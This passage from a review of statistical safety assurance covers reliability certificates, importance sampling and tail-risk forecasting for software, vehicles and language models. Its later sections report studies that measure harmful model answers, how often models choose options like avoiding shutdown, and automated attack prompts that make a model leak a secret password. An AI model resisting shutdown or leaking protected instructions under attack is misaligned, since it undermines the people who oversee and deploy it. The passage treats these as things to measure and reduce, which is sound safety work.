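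*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) considers an assessor who thinks the trials are probably independent but is not certain. The model adds one number to the usual failure rate, the probability that a failure is followed by another failure. When this number is higher than the failure rate, failures come in clusters, and so do successes. In the extreme case, every trial has the same outcome as the first. A system with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 then has a 99.99% chance of passing the whole test, however many trials it has.

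In one of their examples, the assessor is 75% sure that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000 and wants to claim that it is at most 1 in 10,000. Their worst-case prior gives the following confidence in the claim if the assessor also has a 5% doubt that successes cluster:

| Tests without a failure | Trials certainly independent | 5% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 10,000 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
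| 35,000 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 100,000 | over 0.99 | 0.85 |
| 300,000 | over 0.99 | 0.43 |

Confidence falls because even a good system, with a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, has only a 5% chance of passing 300,000 tests in a row, while a poor system with undemanding tests would pass nearly every time. After that many passes, the second possibility is the better explanation of the results, even though it began as only a 5% doubt. The fall doesn't depend on vague beliefs about the failure rate. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), Salako and Zhao gave the assessor a complete prior for that rate, and confidence still rose and then fell towards zero.

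Confidence does not collapse if the system might have no faults. With a 70% belief that it is fault-free and the same 5% doubt, confidence rises to about 93% and stays there. That belief may be reasonable for a simple reactor shutdown system, but not for driving software that learned from data. A few failures can also help, because a failure followed by many successes shows that the trials do not all share one outcome. Confidence can then eventually approach certainty, although each failure means much more testing is required.

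For a team with a long clean record, more tests of the same kind eventually stop helping. The team would do better to examine the tests themselves, for instance by planting known faults to see whether the checking program finds them.

### Missing detail in the operating record

A record can also mislead by leaving things out. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that decides when a driverless car should intervene. The monitor can fail by intervening when nothing is wrong or by missing a real danger. Some logs record which kind of failure occurred, while others record only that the monitor failed.

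Not knowing the type of failure makes no difference if the monitor has never failed, but it matters a great deal after a single failure. In their example, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one error. An assessor who knows which kind of error it was needs about 10 trillion more correct decisions to get back to 95% confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as an assessor who treats all failures alike would require. These quantities are illustrative, and no real test would be this long, but they show that an assessor without this detail errs toward optimism.

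This happens because the stated beliefs allow for good monitors that almost never make one particular kind of error. If that kind of error appears in the log, the monitor is probably not one of the good ones. A log that records only "one failure", without its kind, omits this evidence. The result also depends on the assessor being able to rule out rates below some tiny minimum for both kinds of error. Without that minimum, confidence falls to zero after one failure, and no amount of later success restores it.

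CBI therefore gives the worst case only for the data that go into it. When the kinds of failure are unknown, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the result for every possible combination and using the lowest result. Two unlabelled failures, for example, could be two false alarms, two missed dangers or one of each.

Labels can be hard to obtain even from a detailed log. When the monitor makes the car brake and no crash follows, the braking may have been unnecessary or it may have prevented a crash. Someone has to simulate what the car would have done if the monitor had not intervened, and the simulation may be wrong. Salako and Muhammad leave this source of error out of their calculations.

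### Whether the prior does all the work

A fair objection to CBI is that its conclusion comes mostly from the assessor's beliefs. In the winter and summer example, 1,000 clean winter scenarios raised confidence from 0.83 to 0.85. If the assessor had been 60% sure of the car in each season instead of 80%, the same records would have given 0.72. Changing that one assumption lowers the result by 0.13, while the winter records raised it by only 0.02. The 90% belief that summer is no worse is also hard to check. The shares of difficult conditions, 9% and 14%, make it plausible, but no calculation leads from them to 90% rather than 80% or 95%.

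But any argument from an old record to a new system depends on such beliefs, whether or not anyone states them. An engineer who says "it's basically the same car" is setting φ to 100%. CBI expresses the belief as a number, so a reviewer can challenge it and recalculate the result with a less generous one, as in the previous paragraph. This is an advantage over informal arguments and over ordinary Bayesian inference, where an unjustified assumption can go unnoticed in the shape of the prior distribution.

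The reply does not show that the numbers are right. Salako and Zhao call getting sound beliefs out of experts an open problem. Calling the method "conservative" can also overstate what it guarantees. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, describe its conservatism as "relative, not absolute", because the worst prior depends on the question. Zhao and colleagues show that an assessor who takes the worst prior for "is the failure rate below 1 in 1,000?" and reuses it for "what is the expected failure rate?" will get an answer that is too optimistic.

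The best basis for φ, the confidence that an update has not made the system less safe, is a count of how earlier updates turned out. A developer that has released fifty updates and found that five made the system less safe has some grounds for being 90% sure that the next one will not. But the developer can count only the harmful updates it noticed. If the failures are rare, finding out whether an update made them more common takes the same enormous samples that the old system's record was supposed to replace.

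## Experiments that test improvements with and without certificates

Computer benchmarks are one of the few settings where large samples are easy to collect. A researcher can run an old and a new program on tens of thousands of fresh cases, try to certify the improvement, and then check how the programs that failed certification perform.

### Certifying programs that a language model wrote

In TAILOR, the method of Karimi and colleagues, a language model (Claude Opus 5 in the main experiments) writes and revises a program on a budget of $30 per run. Each version's score is the CVaR of its paired differences from the old method, over the worst 5% of training cases. When the search ends, the team freezes the chosen program and runs it on about 28,000 fresh cases. They certify the program if the 99% confidence upper bound on this CVaR is below zero. The sample must be this large because the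 allowance for unseen cases in the DKW bound stays above 1% until there are about 23,000 cases.

As shown earlier, a negative CVaR of the differences implies a better average and a better tail, where "tail" refers to the gap between a program's cost and the lowest possible cost for the same case. The lowest cost is often impractical to find, but the certificate does not require it, because the new gap always equals the old gap plus the paired difference.

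Quantiles do not have this property. Suppose the old method's gap is 1 in eight of ten cases and 10 in the other two. The new method reduces the gap by 0.5 in eight cases, including the two where it was 10, and increases it by 9 in the remaining two. The 80% quantile of the differences is −0.5, which looks like an improvement, but the 80% quantile of the gaps rises from 1 to 9.5.

The choice of score also changes what the language model writes. In one task, requests reach a computing cluster one at a time, and the program must accept or reject each without knowing how many will follow. The old rule is first come, first served. The team trained on two days of Microsoft Azure traffic and tested on five later days, with five runs for each score. Except for the share of streams, percentages in the table are relative to the old rule's average value.

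| What the search optimised | Average gain | Streams made worse | Average over the worst 5% of differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference | 29.8% | 7.5% | 9.2% worse |
| Average difference, with extra hard training cases | 39.0% | 10.4% | 12.2% worse |
| 95% quantile of differences | 12.3% | 0.2% | 4.1% better |
| CVaR of differences | 12.3% | under 0.01% | 6.0% better |

Programs tuned for the average rejected low-value requests and waited for better ones. This worked on long streams, but short streams often ended before the better requests came. Adding hard cases to the training data did not help, because gains on long streams still outweighed losses on short ones in the score. Programs tuned for CVaR limited how many requests they would reject while waiting. All five received certificates, for improvements of 2.8% to 4.2% across the worst 5% of differences.

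TAILOR's certificates can also be chained. If program B has a certificate against A, and C has one against B, then C is better than A on the same population of cases. But the error probabilities add up, so after ten updates with 99% certificates, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 10%.

### Why eleven runs earned no certificate

Across seven tasks with five runs each, 24 of the 35 runs earned certificates. The other eleven failed for different reasons.

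| Task | Certified runs | Main obstacle in the other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Request admission | 5 of 5 | |
| Virtual-machine packing | 5 of 5 | |
| Offline vector packing | 5 of 5 | |
| Traffic routing | 4 of 5 | No measurable tail improvement |
| Server placement | 3 of 5 | Very loose limit on the largest possible loss |
| Weighted matching | 2 of 5 | Loose limit on the largest possible loss |
| Online vector packing | 0 of 5 | Little or no tail improvement |

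(The virtual-machine certificates involve no sampling. The team ran every case in a finite data set and computed the CVaR exactly, so these certificates cover the recorded cases and no others.)

All five server-placement programs had better observed tails than the old method. Two of them received no certificate because M, their largest possible loss relative to the old method, was 134,000. With 28,000 cases, the bound assigns a loss of M to about 18% of the tail, which adds about 24,000 to the bound, while the largest observed improvement was 28. Closing that gap with data alone would take about 20 billion cases. We can therefore learn almost nothing about these two programs from their missing certificates.

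The results for weighted matching are similar. In this task, a program accepts or rejects possible pairings as they arrive in groups. Two of the five programs can do worse than the old method only in the first group, so M is at most 4. The other three can lose a little in every group, and the lowest upper limits the team could establish for their losses were between 328 and 336.

In online vector packing, programs pack items into as few bins as possible without seeing which items come next. Two of the five programs reverted to the old method, so their upper bound was exactly zero. The programs improved average performance, but on average across the runs, the worst 5% of paired differences showed no improvement. Karimi and colleagues also tried other language models, scores and search methods, but none produced a certificate. A tighter M would not have changed this, because there was little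 or no tail improvement to certify.

About five of the eleven runs were probably real improvements with a loose M, and the other six had little improvement to certify. Both groups get the same final verdict, "inconclusive", but developers can tell them apart by looking at the observed CVaR and the allowance for unseen cases separately.

### Ruling out a certificate in advance

For some tasks, such as the job scheduling described earlier, no program could earn a certificate because the old method is already optimal too often. TAILOR includes a check that can detect this before the search starts. For each case in a sample, it computes a lower limit on the cost of any solution. In packing, this is the total demand divided by the capacity of one machine, rounded up. If the items would fill 7.2 machines, every solution needs at least eight, so if the old method used eight, it was already optimal.

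The check counts the cases where the old method matches the lower limit and computes a lower confidence bound on their share. If the bound exceeds 5%, no program can earn a certificate for the worst 5% of differences, and searching for one would waste money. In the job-scheduling task, the share was 35.5%. Even a sample of 100 cases with 35 matches would put the share above about 24% at 99% confidence.

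This result rules out one certificate, but improvement is still possible, since a known alternative method has a better average on the same job-scheduling task. A certificate could also still exist for a wider tail that holds more than 35.5% of cases.

Passing the check is weak evidence that a certificate is possible. In online vector packing, the old method matched the lower limit on only about 0.03% of cases, yet every attempt at certification failed. The lower limit can also be below the best achievable result, so the old method may be optimal much more often than the check shows.

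### Certifying the training data instead of the policy

TAILOR's certificates compare finished programs, while *Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) certifies something earlier in the process. It studies offline reinforcement learning, in which a robot's controller, or policy, learns from recorded runs without trying actions itself. Each run gets a penalty score for breaking safety rules such as speed limits, and a run is unsafe if its score exceeds a threshold of 20 or 25, depending on the task.

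Their method first trains a scoring model on pairs of short clips, each labelled only with which clip is safer. The model scores whole runs, and the policy learns to imitate those with the best scores. To decide how many runs to keep, Haroon and Fleming take 200 runs at random and record whether each one went over budget. They then test whether at most 25% of the selected runs are unsafe, with a 10% error probability. The test begins with the best-scoring 15% of runs and moves to larger selections until one fails. (All the labels came from the benchmark's own cost function. Human labellers would make mistakes, which could invalidate the certificate.)

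Policies that imitated every recorded run kept their average cost within budget on 2 of 15 tasks. Policies that imitated the selected runs did so on 12 tasks, but only 4 of the 15 tasks received a certificate.

Haroon and Fleming attribute this difference to the strictness of the test. A run that costs 26 against a budget of 25 counts as fully unsafe, although imitating it would do little harm to the average cost. On the Ant and Hopper tasks, more than 25% of the runs in even the best selection were unsafe, so withholding a certificate was correct, even though the policies' average costs were far below budget.

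Even where the data were clean enough, 200 labels were often too few. Only about 30 of the 200 labelled runs fall in the best-scoring 15%, and the test passes only if at most about four of these are unsafe. On the PointGoal1 task, about 12% of the runs in this selection are unsafe, which is half the limit, but a fresh set of 200 labels earns a certificate only 65% of the time. Haroon and Fleming calculate that 360 labels would raise this to 90%. Chance also affected which tasks were certified. HalfCheetah, one of the four certified tasks, earns a certificate in only about a quarter of fresh label sets.

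The certificate covers the training data, not the policy. On the Swimmer task, only 14.5% of the selected runs were unsafe, well below the limit, but the policy's average cost was 59 against a budget of 20. Even policies trained only on safe runs exceeded the budget on three of the 15 tasks. The policy therefore still needs a separate test. The main advantage of certifying the data is that a developer can do it before any policy exists and then reuse the data to train more than one policy.

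### Certificates that appear because of a lucky sample

A test passes when the sample looks safe, which can happen by chance. On a task called PointGoal2, slightly more than 25% of runs are unsafe even in the best selection, so any certificate would be false. About 5% of label sets produce one anyway. A developer can therefore follow a valid procedure with a low error probability and still reach a false conclusion.

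Haroon and Fleming measured how much this selection effect matters. They drew 500 fresh sets of 200 labels for each combination of task and trained scoring model, across 20 tasks. Whenever a certificate appeared, they used the labels that had just passed the test to make a naive estimate of the chance that more than 25% of the selected runs were unsafe. This estimate averaged 0.04, but the realised rate was 0.43.

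The 0.43 is an average that gives equal weight to each combination of task and scoring model, however many certificates it produced. In several combinations, certificates were rare and always false. The task-level figures imply that about 9% of all certificates were false, compared with an average naive estimate of about 3%. The false rate is therefore roughly three times the naive estimate for a typical certificate, and the gap is far larger for a certificate from a task that rarely produces them.

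None of this contradicts the certificate's guarantee, which limits the chance that a label set both earns a certificate and is misleading. Haroon and Fleming found that this happened in at most 7.8% of label sets for any task and sample size, below the promised 10%. But a developer who already holds a certificate needs to know how often such certificates are false, and for that the guarantee implies only

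chance that a certificate is false ≤ 10% / (chance of earning a certificate)

If certificates appear 65% of the time, at most 15% of them are false. If they appear 5% of the time, the formula gives no useful limit. A developer can estimate the chance of earning a certificate from the same 200 labels, but this estimate tends to be too high when certificates are rare, which is when the developer most needs it.

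The same effect occurs without a certificate. A team that releases an update whenever the test result looks good enough will release some updates because of a lucky sample. This can happen even if the team tests a single candidate on fresh data, so it is a separate problem from choosing the best of many candidates.

### Approximate guarantees that need less data

Exact bounds need a lot of data because they must hold for every possible distribution of losses. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* calls algorithms "Seldonian" if they break a user's rule with at most a stated probability. It also proposes "quasi-Seldonian" algorithms, which replace the exact bound with an approximate one, based on a method such as Student's t-test or the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed data.

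For an average loss, the two kinds of upper bound are

exact (Hoeffding): observed average + b × √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

approximate (t-test): observed average + t × s / √n

Here b is the range of possible losses, s is the observed standard deviation, and t is about 1.65 for a large sample at 95% confidence. If the range is ten times the standard deviation, the t-test needs only about 1/55 as much data for the same margin.

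The measured reduction in training data was larger in a simulation of job applicants. The algorithm predicted each applicant's ability from the quality of a résumé, under a rule that average prediction errors for two groups must not differ by more than 0.1. Ordinary regression gave a difference of 0.67, even with unlimited data. The exact method needed about 500,000 training examples to return a solution more than half the time, while the t-test method needed about 1,500. In 2,000 trials at each sample size, the exact method never broke the rule, and the t-test method broke it less often than the 5% allowed.

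A second experiment used a simulator of type 1 diabetes. A quasi-Seldonian algorithm adjusted insulin doses and was not allowed to make low blood sugar more common. It never did so in 200 trials, and it found improvements with three to six months of data. A standard algorithm often made low blood sugar more common, although its score penalised this. By the rule of three, 200 trials without a violation put the quasi-Seldonian algorithm's error rate in that simulator below about 1.5%, with 95% confidence.

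These results are encouraging for averages of frequent, moderate losses, but they do not carry over to rare disasters. Approximate guarantees are least reliable for these disasters, which matter most here. Suppose a system's loss is 100 in one case in 1,000 and zero otherwise, so its average loss is 0.1. A sample of 1,500 cases has a 22% chance of containing no losses. The observed mean and standard deviation are then both zero, so the t-test's upper bound on the average loss is also zero. The bound is therefore too low 22% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. The bootstrap has the same problem because it cannot resample a loss that is not in the data.

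### Tail limits that hold only on average

A guarantee can be correct but weaker than the user thinks. Huang, Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, test this on software that marks polyps in medical images. The software flags every pixel whose score passes a threshold, and the loss is the share of the polyp that it misses. They aimed to keep the average loss over the worst 10% of images (CVaR) at or below 0.2.

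An earlier method chooses the threshold from a set of calibration images and guarantees that CVaR is at most 0.2 on average over all the calibration sets a user could draw. But each hospital has only one calibration set. If half of the possible sets led to a CVaR of 0.1 and the other half to 0.3, the average would be 0.2, so the guarantee would hold even though half of all hospitals exceeded the limit.

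Huang and colleagues split 1,781 images at random 1,000 times, using 1,000 images to set up each method and 781 to test it. They wanted the limit to hold in at least 80% of the trials. The earlier method met the limit in 65% of trials, and in 58% for entropic risk, another measure that gives extra weight to large losses. The earlier method has no setting for the required success rate, so raising that rate did not help.

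The paper's own method uses an upper confidence bound on the tail risk, and it met the limit in 83% of trials for CVaR and 93% for entropic risk. For CVaR, this required little extra caution, as the median flagged area rose from 7.98 to 8.45 times the size of the polyp. For entropic risk, it rose from 1.74 to 2.74 times. Both methods flagged about eight times the polyp's area to meet the CVaR limit, which may be a bigger obstacle to clinical use than the difference between the guarantees.

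### When the data shift

The earlier method in the polyp experiment is a conformal method. The simplest of these, conformal prediction, gives a set of possible answers instead of one, and uses past cases to make the set large enough to contain the right answer at least, say, 90% of the time. It works with any model, but it assumes that past and future cases are exchangeable, which roughly means that their order doesn't matter. Under distribution shift, this assumption fails and the 90% is no longer guaranteed.

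The average can also hide the worst result of such a shift. If ten diseases were equally common, and the sets contained the right answer 95% of the time for nine of them but 5% of the time for the tenth, average coverage would be 86%. That looks like a small shortfall from 90%, but the sets would miss the right answer for 95% of patients with the tenth disease.

Some shifts are easier to handle because the developer causes them. If a new policy chooses different actions from the old one and nothing else changes, the developer knows exactly how the two differ and can reweight the old records. Suppose the old policy takes action A 90% of the time and action B 10% of the time, and these fail at rates of 1% and 8%. A new policy takes each action half of the time. Each old record of A then counts 0.56 times and each record of B counts 5 times, which gives the new policy's failure rate of 4.5%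 before anyone has used it. Reweighting makes the estimate less precise, because most of it depends on the few records of B.

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that estimating the risk of many new policies in this way and deploying the boldest one that looks safe favours policies whose risk the data happen to understate. Its method instead starts from the safe policy and moves towards bolder ones only as long as every policy considered so far passes, with an added allowance for error.

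For problems like these, earlier conformal methods often had only asymptotic guarantees, which become accurate as the amount of data grows without limit. They do not bound the error with 200 or 2,000 cases. Many earlier methods also assume that a more cautious setting never increases the loss. In a simulation where this was false, the standard method exceeded its risk limit, while the method of Prinster and colleagues stayed within it.

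Their guarantee holds for a finite sample, but only if the loss has a maximum, the procedure does not depend too much on any single record, and the environment responds to each action as it did before. A new city or a change in users' behaviour would violate the last condition, and reweighting by the policies' actions cannot correct for either change. The guarantee limits the expected loss, not the tail. Like the earlier method's guarantee in the polyp experiment, it holds only on average over the calibration sets a developer might have drawn.

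### How uncertified improvements fared on fresh data

In the experiments that allow a direct count, most uncertified improvements were real. Both uncertified server-placement programs reduced the tail gap. In Haroon and Fleming's experiment, policies stayed within budget on all four tasks with certified data and on eight of the eleven without it. Haroon and Fleming repeated the original evaluation with 2,000 fresh runs per policy instead of 100 and reached the same verdict on all 15 tasks.

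However, the verdicts were about average costs, which hid some serious problems. On the PointCircle1 task, the average was within the budget of 25, but two of the five trained policies had costs of 59 and 28. Individual runs also exceeded the budget fairly often. Across all tasks, the upper bound on the share of such runs was 22%, compared with 63% for policies that imitated every recorded run.

Haroon and Fleming also used the 2,000 runs to try to certify each policy's average cost, and they succeeded on ten of the 15 tasks. Of the five failures, three had an average cost over budget, and one was PointCircle1. Only the fifth, CarButton2, looks like a safe system that narrowly missed a certificate, with an upper bound of 26.1 against a budget of 25. A missing certificate was therefore much stronger evidence of a problem here than it was with the training data, because this test measured the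 policy's average cost directly.

Improvements often did not carry over to fresh cases that differed from the ones used for tuning. Karimi and colleagues also tuned programs to reduce the largest gap they could find on small problems, where computing the best solution is feasible. On larger problems, these programs had much worse tail performance in weighted matching. In online vector packing, they did worse than the old method on 11% of cases, compared with 0.08% for programs tuned with TAILOR. In traffic routing, the two approaches performed about equally well.

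Most of the server-placement programs that the search produced also exceeded their 5-millisecond limit on fresh cases, including some with much better tails. The team had rejected any candidate that ran too slowly on the training cases. TAILOR's certificates cover only the quality of a program's solutions, so even a certified program could be too slow to use.

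## Estimating failures too rare to appear in ordinary tests

A failure that happens once in a million cases would probably not appear even among the 28,000 fresh cases that Karimi and colleagues used. Few developers can run enough direct tests to observe such a failure, so they estimate its frequency from a smaller sample and an assumption. They may assume that they know where the failures are, that the worst cases follow a pattern visible in milder ones, or that different parts of the system's internal state vary independently. If the assumption is false, the estimate can be far too low, often with no sign of the error in the test results.

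### Making failures common, then correcting for it

Importance sampling makes failures more common in a test than in real use and then corrects for the difference. Suppose a simulated car follows another car, and the car in front brakes hard on 1 trip in 10,000. The car behind crashes on 20% of those trips and on no others. Its true crash rate is 2 in 100,000 trips, so a test of 1,000 ordinary trips has a 98% chance of containing no crash.

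The team can instead force hard braking on 500 of the 1,000 trips and leave the other 500 ordinary. About 100 trips then end in a crash. Hard braking is 5,000 times as common in this test as in real traffic, so each crash counts as 1/5,000 of a crash:

100 × (1/5,000) / 1,000 = 2 in 100,000

The standard error is about 9.5% of the estimate. Achieving the same precision with ordinary trips would take about 5.6 million of them. In general, each failure x gets the weight p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the probability of x in real use and q(x) is its probability in the test. The estimate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of test trips.

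An ideal test would contain only failures, in the same proportions as in real use. Each failure's weight would then equal the true failure rate, so a single trip would give that rate exactly. Nobody can build this test without already knowing the failure rate. Practical methods approximate it by learning from failures they have already found, and *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) notes that this takes many examples.

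### When the test misses a kind of failure

Now suppose that low sun blinds the car's camera on 1 trip in 5,000, and the car crashes on half of those trips. This adds 10 crashes per 100,000 trips, so the true rate is 12 in 100,000. The team does not know about the problem and does nothing to make low sun more common in the test.

There is a 95% chance that none of the 500 ordinary trips ends in a low-sun crash. The estimate is then still about 2 in 100,000, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.6 to 2.4, although the true rate is six times as high. In the other 5% of tests, a low-sun crash usually appears once. Ordinary trips make up only half of the test, so this crash gets a weight of 2, and the estimate jumps to about 202 in 100,000. The method is unbiased, meaning that its estimates average out to the true rate over many repetitions. But a team that runs the test once will most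 likely get an estimate that is much too low and looks precise.

A larger test can make the false precision worse. With 10,000 trips, the interval narrows to about 1.9 to 2.1, but the test still misses the low-sun crashes 61% of the time. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022), a paper on self-driving cars, warns that rare failures can cause a "dangerous underestimation" that is extremely hard to detect. The usual warning sign in importance sampling is a few results with very large weights, but these don't appear when a test misses a whole kind of failure.

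Keeping some ordinary trips in the test is a partial safeguard. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, a 2026 article from the certification company DNV, recommends this mixture because it keeps the results stable when the team's picture of the failures is wrong. In the example, the mixture limits every weight to 2. But the ordinary trips provide little evidence about unknown failures. By the rule of three, 500 ordinary trips without a crash show only that other kinds of crash happen on fewer than 6 trips in 1,000, which is 300 times the team's estimate. To certify a rate near 2 in 100,000, the team would need a separate argument that it has found every important kind of crash.

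### From the simulator to the road

Rare-event methods suit driving simulators because a simulator can produce any traffic situation on demand. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018), an early example, begins with the difficulty of defining correct driving. For instance, it is unclear whether a car makes a mistake if it runs a red light to avoid a collision and nothing else happens. The paper instead measures how often the time to collision falls below a chosen threshold in standard traffic. This measure also distinguishes near misses from uneventful trips, so a search can use it to move toward crashes.

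*Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* uses a neural network trained to choose the test cases. The method needed 43 times fewer samples than ordinary testing to reach a 10% relative error, and it was over 600 times as efficient for a traffic-sign classifier with very rare errors.

DNV describes a 2026 method by Dietrich and colleagues that adds an upper confidence bound. Engineers first use a statistical model to estimate the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions, choosing each new test near that boundary. They then oversample the dangerous side, reweight the results and compute an upper limit on the failure probability, for example at 99.9% confidence. In a study of adaptive cruise control, they used a simple model to calculate a supposedly safe set of speeds and distances, then tested it with a more realistic model. The failures lay in a small region near the edge of the set,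 where ordinary sampling easily misses them. The new method converged faster there, and gave tighter bounds for a drone that had to stay within a range of heights.

The cruise-control study shows that a more realistic model can reveal errors in a simple one. The realistic model may also contain errors, and DNV says the bound holds only if the simulator resembles the real system and the assumed operating conditions are right.

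A team can check these two assumptions only with data from outside the simulator. In the car-following example, the estimate is proportional to the frequency of hard braking. If drivers actually brake hard on 1 trip in 2,000, the crash rate from this cause is five times the estimate, and more simulation will not reveal the error. Measuring a frequency of 1 in 10,000 to within about 10% takes around a million real trips, but these can be recorded in other people's cars before the new car exists. The 20% chance of a crash after hard braking depends on the new car. A hundred staged emergencies on a test track would measure it to within about 4 percentage points (one standard error), if the track is a fair substitute for the road.

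### Rare answers from language models

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. A single safe answer is therefore weak evidence that the next will be safe. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions to five small models. They first had each model always choose the most likely next word, then drew 10,000 random answers to each question.

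| Model | Questions with a harmful answer when the model always chose the likeliest word | Questions with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Drawing 10,000 answers to every question takes a lot of compute. Importance sampling reduces the number needed by drawing answers from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then weighting each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. This matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It could estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers, whereas 500 direct samples would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time. It also worked at least as well as direct sampling for flattery and invented facts, and its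 advantage was largest where these were rarest.

Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 direct samples per question, but left out every question for which those samples contained no harmful answer. At a true rate of 1 in 10,000, this happens 37% of the time, and at lower rates it happens more often. The check therefore provides little evidence about the accuracy of the smallest estimates, such as 5 in a trillion for one question to Phi-4.

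That estimate also depended heavily on wording. When another language model rewrote the question in 25 ways without trying to make it more effective, the riskiest version had an estimated probability of 1.5 in 1,000, which is 300 million times higher than the original estimate. Direct sampling confirmed that the rewrites with the highest estimates produced harmful answers relatively quickly. An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to what will happen when thousands of people ask the same question in their own words.

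The method assumes that the altered copy gives the same kinds of harmful answer as the original. If the original gives a rare kind that the copy almost never gives, the estimate will be too low, as with the low-sun crashes. A user can compare the method with direct sampling on questions where harm is common enough to sample directly, but agreement there does not guarantee agreement when the rate is 1 in a million.

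A second assumption is that the judge, another language model that decides which answers are harmful, makes very few mistakes. If the true rate of harmful answers is 1 in 10,000, a judge that wrongly flags 1 harmless answer in 1,000 would produce a measured rate of 11 in 10,000. People can find these false alarms by reading the flagged answers. Harmful answers that the judge misses are harder to find, because they are mixed in with thousands of harmless ones. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which outside auditors often lack.

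### Extrapolating from the worst cases in a test

Importance sampling of answers estimates the risk for a particular question, but a deployed model will receive millions of questions that nobody tested. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a small test to forecast the worst of these. For each test question, the paper measures the probability p that the model's answer shows a particular unwanted behaviour. Even when every answer in the test is safe, p distinguishes a question with a 1% chance of a bad answer from one with a 1 in a billion chance.

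Their forecast relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tails of different distributions approach one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume a shape called the Gumbel, for which a suitable scale turns the tail into a straight line. They give each question the score

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

and assume that, for high scores, the share S of questions scoring above ψ follows

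ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

They find a and b from the ten highest scores in the test. Setting S to 1/n then gives the score that the worst of n questions should roughly reach. Here is an invented example for a test of 1,000 questions:

| Number of questions | Highest probability of the behaviour | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100,000,000 | test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | forecast |
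| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | forecast |

Each tenfold increase in the number of questions halves the number of zeros in the worst question's odds, a constant step of about 0.69 on the ψ scale. The test alone shows that none of its questions had more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of a bad answer. The forecast is that a deployment of 100,000 questions will probably include one with a bad-answer chance near 10%.

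Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 questions to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. With 900 questions and a target of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the test sizes, the straight-line method was off by an average factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), compared with about 250 (2.4 orders) for a bell curve fitted to all the scores. The straight-line forecasts were too low 34% of the time, and the bell-curve forecasts 72%.

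The forecasts were wrong by a factor of 50 on average, but Jones and colleagues report that 72% were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute, but a model could convey the same information in many other sentences. In a smaller test that counted any answer containing a key term, the average error was only a factor of 1.5. The researchers also forecast how often a model would choose options such as avoiding shutdown in multiple-choice questions. The average error was 5 percentage points overall, but 14 points in the cases where a developer most needs a forecast, when no test prompt had yet made the bad option more likely than the good one.

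Without data beyond the test, the method assumes that the line stays straight there. A user can partly check this by fitting the line to 1,000 questions and comparing the forecast with results on 10,000 new ones. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, while a popular model receives billions of questions a day. The method also assumes that test and deployment questions come from the same population, which is doubtful when attackers change their questions in response to the model's answers.

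Angell and colleagues also accurately predicted the worst risk on unseen questions, but they tested new wordings rather than new topics. They randomly divided 7,725 rewrites of 309 questions, using 30% to make the forecast and 70% to check it, so nearly every question had versions in both groups.

### Failure modes that the test set leaves out

A rare kind of question can make a forecast far too low even if the test scores lie on a perfectly straight line. In the example above, suppose that 1 question in 5,000 contains a trick that gives a 90% chance of a bad answer. A test of 1,000 questions has an 82% chance of containing no such question, and the worst-case forecast for 10,000 questions would then still be a 1 in 100 chance of a bad answer. But a deployment of that size has an 86% chance of including the trick, so the true worst case is usually a 90% chance.

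In *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) analyze how such gaps affect the method of Jones and colleagues. They show that when the tail is well behaved, fitting a line to the ten highest scores tends to make the forecast slightly too high. This errs on the side of caution and is consistent with the finding that only 34% of the earlier forecasts were too low. A rare failure mode that is absent from the test but present in deployment biases the forecast downward, and this bias can be much larger than the usual overestimate.

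The margin was too small on real conversations. Schwarzer and Niekum took user messages marked as toxic from a public data set and measured the probability that a model's reply began with a word from a blocklist. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

Schwarzer and Niekum also tried to make the models easier to forecast. In one experiment, a small language model had a secret password in its instructions and had to keep it from users. About 0.3% of the prompts came from an automated attack and were much more effective than the rest. A test of 44 prompts contained none of these about 87% of the time, while a deployment of 891 prompts almost always contained at least one. They then trained the model to reduce the difference between the forecast and the actual worst cases. On passwords not used in training, the squared error of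 the forecast fell by a factor of about 60, and the highest probability of a leak fell by about 40 orders of magnitude.

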